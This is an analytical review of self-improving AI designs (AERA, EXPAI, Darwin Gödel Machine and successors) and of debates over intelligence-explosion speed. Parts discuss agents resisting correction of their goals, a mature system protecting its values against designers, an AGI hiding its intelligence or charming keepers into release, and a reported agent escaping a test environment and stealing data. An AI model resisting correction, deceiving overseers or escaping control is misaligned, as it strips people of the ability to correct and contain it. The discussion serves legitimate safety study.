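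Rare disasters cause a similar problem. If acting on a granule leads to catastrophe once in 10,000 uses, it has about a 90% chance of causing none in its first 1,000. The system would then rate the granule as more reliable than ever, and deleting it after a catastrophe would not undo the harm.

A theoretical paper in the same conference proceedings asks when an agent can safely have the power to modify itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider agents that choose whatever action has the highest expected value:

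value = E[ u(1) + γu(2) + γ²u(3) + … ]

Here u is the utility at each step, between 0 and 1, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. They compare three types of agent.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Expects its rewritten self to act differently? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | Gives itself a trivial goal, then cares only about survival |
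| Ignorant | Its present one | No | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum forever. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, but a realistic one does not, because it foresees that its future self would stop trying to win, which is bad by its present standards. They prove that self-modification is harmless for the realistic agent, in the sense that every later version will still act optimally by the original utility function.

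EXPAI does not meet the conditions of this theorem. It evaluates plans against its current requirements, but Steunebrink lists "no reasoning about self-modifications" as a design feature, so it is closest to the ignorant agent. Its protection against accidental self-damage comes from keeping changes small and preventing it from modifying some routines.

The theorem also assumes perfect choices, and small errors can ruin the result. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose every choice comes within a small error ε of the best one. They calculate how much value such an agent could lose after t steps of self-modification, in the worst case:

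loss = min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most value the agent could ever obtain. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss starts at 0.01 out of 10 and reaches the full 10 by step 67. This happens because the agent discounts the future, so it may accept a rewrite that looks almost harmless now but will do great damage later. An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs does not get worse over time in this way.

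The calculation shows that limiting the error of each step is not enough to limit the total error, so much depends on whether people can correct the system. It does not show that EXPAI would deteriorate, because it assumes an agent that can rewrite anything at any moment and that nobody can correct, whereas EXPAI makes small changes under human supervision.

Correction may be harder than the 2016 paper suggests. A realistic agent resists changes to its utility function because it judges a new goal by its current ones and counts it as a loss. EXPAI's simulations could lead it to resist too. If the robot learned that its owner was about to remove a goal, it would predict that the goal would go unmet, and it might try to stop the owner. Steunebrink wants something close to this resistance in a mature system. His slides describe an agent that is open to new constraints early in life and less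 open later. Once its values have settled, the agent should protect them, even against people who give it tasks that violate them. That would stop a malicious user, but it could also stop a designer who had found a mistake.

### Test Theory

Steunebrink and colleagues distinguish epistemological integrity, where a change does not break useful knowledge or skills, from action integrity, where it does not lead to acts that violate people's constraints. A robot that learns to pick locks may keep all its other skills but use the new one to enter a neighbour's flat. The safeguards on granules are for epistemological integrity, and the researchers do not claim that small changes are enough to make a system safe. For action integrity, they rely on teaching the system and testing it as it grows, and they call their proposed method Test Theory.

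A test has five parts: a task set out as requirements, an agent, pressure, a stakeholder who judges the performance, and consequences. The stakeholder may decide to deploy the system, teach it more or scrap it. A test may also reveal a mistake in the requirements, which people then correct.

The main thing to test is understanding. Someone who understands a thing well should know how to make it, destroy it, and use it in both ordinary and new ways. In the paper's example, an agent is shown a picture of an upside-down table and asked whether it is a table. An agent that can only answer yes or no shows very little understanding. A better answer is that it could be one if somebody turned it over, because tables are usually used to hold things above the ground. An agent that climbs on a table to reach something high up shows still more understanding.

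Thórisson and colleagues give a different list of signs that an agent understands something, namely that it can predict it, achieve goals with it, explain it and recreate it. They suggest scoring each ability from 0 to 1 but leave open how to test for it. According to the 2016 paper, the group was still working on a classification of tasks that would not require the agent to understand natural language.

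Applying pressure means setting a task that the agent can complete only by coming close to breaking its constraints, both those of the test and long-term ones such as not harming people. A hospital robot might have ten minutes to take medicine down a crowded corridor and have to choose between arriving late and pushing past patients. Testers would begin with cases where failure does little harm. Pressure is the most useful part of the proposal because it lets testers look for failures instead of waiting for them. Without it, an agent could pass 1,000 tests in a row and still have a failure rate of about 0.3%.

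Testers would also add interference, such as noise or a shortage of computing power, and watch how performance falls. If the agent degrades gracefully, with performance falling slowly, people have time to step in. Steunebrink and colleagues think an agent that performs well up to some point and then fails suddenly can still be trustworthy if it recognises the interference and reports that its confidence is falling. For example, a self-driving car in thickening fog might stay in lane while warning that it may soon be unable to.

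These warnings are useful only if they are accurate, and the paper cites image classifiers that labelled a few orange stripes as a baseball with high confidence. The warnings must also be honest. The researchers want regular tests before the system becomes too powerful or capable of deception, but they do not explain how testers would recognise that point, and a system that had passed it could hide this from them. Test Theory is also their response to the risk that a system will bypass its drives by altering its own hardware. Careful programming cannot prevent this, so people need evidence that the system would not be motivated to do it.

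The group does not appear to have completed Test Theory. In October 2016, Kumar reported that Steunebrink and his colleagues were still working out what to teach such agents, in what order and how to test them, and had not published their requirements for teaching ethical values. A year after the original proposal, Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink (2017) were still describing what a test theory should do in *The Pedagogical Pentagon*. They knew of none that covered every way of getting information about a learner. They offered a framework for research on teaching machines but said a full theory was far beyond the paper's scope. The 2022 paper on Holon by Steunebrink and colleagues mentions neither EXPAI nor Test Theory.

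## What the work implies about an intelligence explosion

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which dates from the mid-1960s, has four steps:

1. Suppose that a machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until machine intelligence left human intelligence far behind.

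The last step holds only if each generation improves enough on the one before, and arrives soon enough, for the process to keep going, a premise Good left unstated. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives an example where the process stops. A program that speeds up other programs can also process its own source code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would find nothing left to improve.

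Yampolskiy calls this weak self-improvement. In the strong form, which Good's argument requires, a system also improves its ability to improve itself. His paper summarises the Reykjavik group's ideas about bounded autonomy and learning by experiment, but it describes strong self-improvement as purely theoretical, with no working examples. Eleven years later, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applied his classification to current systems and found that none in use had convincingly reached the strong form.

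### What each bound limits

AERA's mission limits which goals the system pursues, but not how fast it improves. A controller whose goal is to keep a power grid's supply steady could improve slowly or explosively. Designers could add a constraint on growth, such as a ban on obtaining more processors, but AERA may break a constraint to serve a higher-priority goal. The mission can even speed up improvement, since more knowledge helps with almost any difficult goal.

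The protected parts are also meant to control the direction in which a system develops. In AERA they have the side effect of limiting improvement, because the fixed executive contains the learning procedures. AERA can improve its knowledge but cannot replace its way of learning. Compiling reliable models into machine code would make it faster without removing this limit.

This is the strongest obstacle to an explosion in the 2013 design, but the group's safety argument does not depend on it. A later designer could let the system revise its learning procedures and still lock the code that manages its drives.

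Yampolskiy doubts that such locks would hold, because he expects a system that becomes smarter and more rational to remove the constraints people programmed into it. This is too strong as a general claim, since the realistic agents Everitt and colleagues studied keep their original goals. But the group also worries that a system might find a way around a constraint.

Of the three bounds, only the one on resources limits speed directly, and it is also the easiest to loosen. With twice as many processors, AERA could run more jobs and try more speculative models. Knowledge is harder to increase because AERA gets it from experience, though several copies of a system could pool what they learn. A system could therefore improve very fast on a large enough computer while staying within all three bounds.

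### Teaching before the "deadline of control"

Steunebrink did not expect the bounds to keep AI weaker than people. In January 2017 he spoke at the Beneficial AI conference, which produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for AI research. He argued that controlling a powerful entity takes another at least as powerful, so if AIs become much more powerful than people and their tools, they will have to control themselves. His list of bounds in this talk included ethics, which should apply across all tasks, and left out the protected parts of the architecture.

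On this view, an AI's ethical values must stabilise before it becomes able, by force or persuasion, to stop someone from pressing its off-switch. Steunebrink called this point the "deadline of control" and wanted teaching to be complete by then. He put more of the responsibility on the AI's teachers than on its programmers.

The speed of improvement therefore matters a great deal to his plan. A system with an eighth of the power at which people lose control would reach that level in three years if its power doubled every year, but in three months if it doubled every month. Its teachers would also need to know what that level was, and the group never finished the tests that might have revealed it.

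Steunebrink also criticised a draft principle that would have required any AI that modifies algorithms to preserve the "verifiable safety of the full new system". He called this approach "wrong and unsafe", presumably because the group distrusts proof. Under a newer draft, systems whose self-improvement could lead to exponential growth would be subject to strict safety and control measures. He thought this still missed the main problem of getting an AI to understand how a chain of events leads to a violation of ethical constraints. But his own plan needs such measures, since people must keep control until they finish teaching the AI.

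The group had made the case for teaching two years earlier in *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015), which argues that any practical artificial general intelligence (AGI) will start in a harmless, "baby-like" state, with no experience and only the resources people give it. Nobody can predict from its source code how it will behave years later, so its upbringing matters as much as its design. The group proposed letting it develop only as far as people are comfortable with, and using what they observe to make it safer.

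The main objection is that an AGI could hide its intelligence or charm its keepers into releasing it. Bieger and colleagues reply that a baby-level system could do neither, and that even under the most extreme forecasts it would not go from harmless to threatening in a single step. People would thus have a chance to intervene, and they should easily notice a system that was radically improving itself or acquiring resources.

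This reply is reasonable for a system like AERA, which starts with a small seed, but it is much weaker for current AI. Bieger and colleagues warn that an AI could acquire vast knowledge once it could both read and use the internet, and an agent built on a large language model can read from the start. Detection has also proved harder than they expected. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a test environment, broken into another AI company's system and stolen data. Nobody discovered the breach for several days, according to Schlak's (2026) Der Spiegel article, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*

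### How fast improvement could go

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely even if machines can improve themselves. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he objects to the assumption that growth would keep accelerating while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude. He points out that a 1960 model extrapolated the population growth of its day and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

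One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it produced less than one. Another is that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but not the rest, the whole would become at most ten times faster. Physical limits, such as the energy a chip can take without overheating, would also slow growth. Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks.

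Thorstad also criticises David Chalmers, who defended the premise missing from Good's argument by claiming that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than the average person, designed the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that growth would continue.

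These are good reasons not to assume an explosion, but they do not rule one out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, begins with a common model of growth:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

A is the AI's capability, t is time and k is a constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, so its graph approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. In a version where A stands for the efficiency of AI researchers and the amount of hardware is fixed:

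r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find means that β is greater than zero, but growth still explodes in this model if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, r is 1.2. His evidence from chess also depends on the rating scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent.

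*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) then adds a constraint that the simple model leaves out. Improvement comes in cycles, and each cycle takes time. If Tₙ is the length of the nth cycle, an asymptote requires capability to grow without limit and infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞

This holds if the first cycle takes two years and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, because all the cycles together then take four years. It fails if every cycle must take some minimum time, even a second, however much the system gains in each.

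Learning from experience creates such a minimum. Under AERA's formula, a model needs nine correct predictions in a row to reach a reliability of 0.9. If a robot takes a minute to cross a shiny floor, it needs nine minutes to bring a model of how its wheels slip to that reliability, and a faster processor would not shorten this time. Nine robots could share the trials and finish in one minute, but no sooner. A system can test many unrelated changes at once, but it has to test changes that build on each other one after another, so a sequence of 100 such improvements would take one robot at least 15 hours.

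Simulation could remove this minimum, since a simulated robot can cross a floor as fast as the computer allows, but only if the simulator already includes the relevant facts, such as how slippery the floor is. The system may be running the experiment to learn those facts. For tasks done entirely on a computer, such as writing software, the system can run real tests at machine speed. The group's reliance on learning from experience would therefore slow a household robot much more than a system that writes software.

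Even with a minimum cycle time, growth could be extremely fast. A system that doubled its capability every week would be about 4.5 quadrillion times as capable after a year. Far slower progress could still be dangerous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of AI progress each year. Tenfold is also the ceiling in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck.

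Schmidhuber told Schlak in 2026 that "the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power". He thinks the real leap will come when robots can operate the machines and tools that now need people, because they could then build more robots and improve them. This would loosen the resource bound, since the machines would make their own hardware. However, factories and mines have some of the longest cycles. According to the Forethought essay, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. Robots might shorten that a great deal, but they would still have to build and test physical equipment.

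### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The best-known recent system of this kind also replaces proof with testing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a language model with a program that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a set of programming tests. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of agents, any of which may become the parent of another version. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to become parents.

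| | AERA | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Small models inside one running system | The code of a whole agent |
| Where testing happens | In normal operation | In a sandbox, on programming tests |
| Fate of weak versions | The executive deletes them | The archive keeps those that can still edit code |
| What stays fixed | Learning procedures and management of drives | The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents |
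| Starting knowledge | A small seed | Everything the language model has learned |

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

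Zhang and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison the AERA experiments lacked, in which the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improvements could not help produce further ones. The best score on SWE-bench was then 39%, which suggests that about a third of the 30-point gain came from agents getting better at modifying agents. Without the archive, the score reached only 23%.

The gains did not always carry over to other language models. On SWE-bench, the improved agent raised a newer model's score from 19% to 59.5%, but on Polyglot it raised two other models' scores by only about one percentage point. Cycles were also slow for a system that works entirely in software. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent.

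Later systems have changed how the search works. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) rate an agent by its descendants' success as well as its own. Their system scored 56.7% on SWE-bench, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same comparison, and used less than half the processor time. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves the agents and their evaluators together. Its developers call the work preliminary.

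*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest approach to strong self-improvement, an agent that can also edit the procedure that produces its modifications. AERA cannot rewrite its learning procedures in this way. After the agent practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, the resulting procedure helped produce better agents for grading mathematics, a task not included in the practice. However, the language model and evaluation method stayed fixed in these experiments, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet shown self-accelerating improvement.

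There is little sign that AERA or EXPAI influenced this work. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper cites Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine but nothing by Nivel, Thórisson or Steunebrink. Wang and colleagues list the 2013 AERA report among earlier self-improving agents, but Schmidhuber is an author of both papers. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) covers bounded recursive self-improvement in part of one sentence in its history of the field.

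Other accounts go straight from the Gödel machine to language models. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Steunebrink's work on the Gödel machine, then credits language-model agents with making the idea feasible. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also leaves AERA out of its account of systems inspired by the Gödel machine. The newer researchers probably turned to testing because they, like the Reykjavik group, found proof impractical, not because of AERA.

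### AI systems that do AI research

AI can also help improve itself by doing the research that leads to the next model. This is closer to Good's argument than AERA is, because it produces a new machine rather than just new knowledge in an existing one.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this ability, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The same coding agent carried out everyone's experiments, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

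The best expert attempt on each task took 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same result, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Because the experiments ran one after another, greater efficiency directly shortens this part of the improvement cycle.

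The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023, with no acceleration, even though the models were reaching a given result much sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model. This raised the estimated chance that better research judgement alone would set off an intelligence explosion from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. These figures depend on the trend continuing and on the tasks being representative of research at leading AI companies. The tasks were deliberately easy to score and gave quick feedback, unlike much real research.

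Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who told Schlak in June 2026 that he was about to join OpenAI, argues that people still decide which part of a system to improve and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. The *TasteVal* experiment also left both tasks to people, who chose the problems and supplied the scores. Jeff Clune, a co-author of the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* papers, is more optimistic about solving the remaining problems. He told Schlak that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five.
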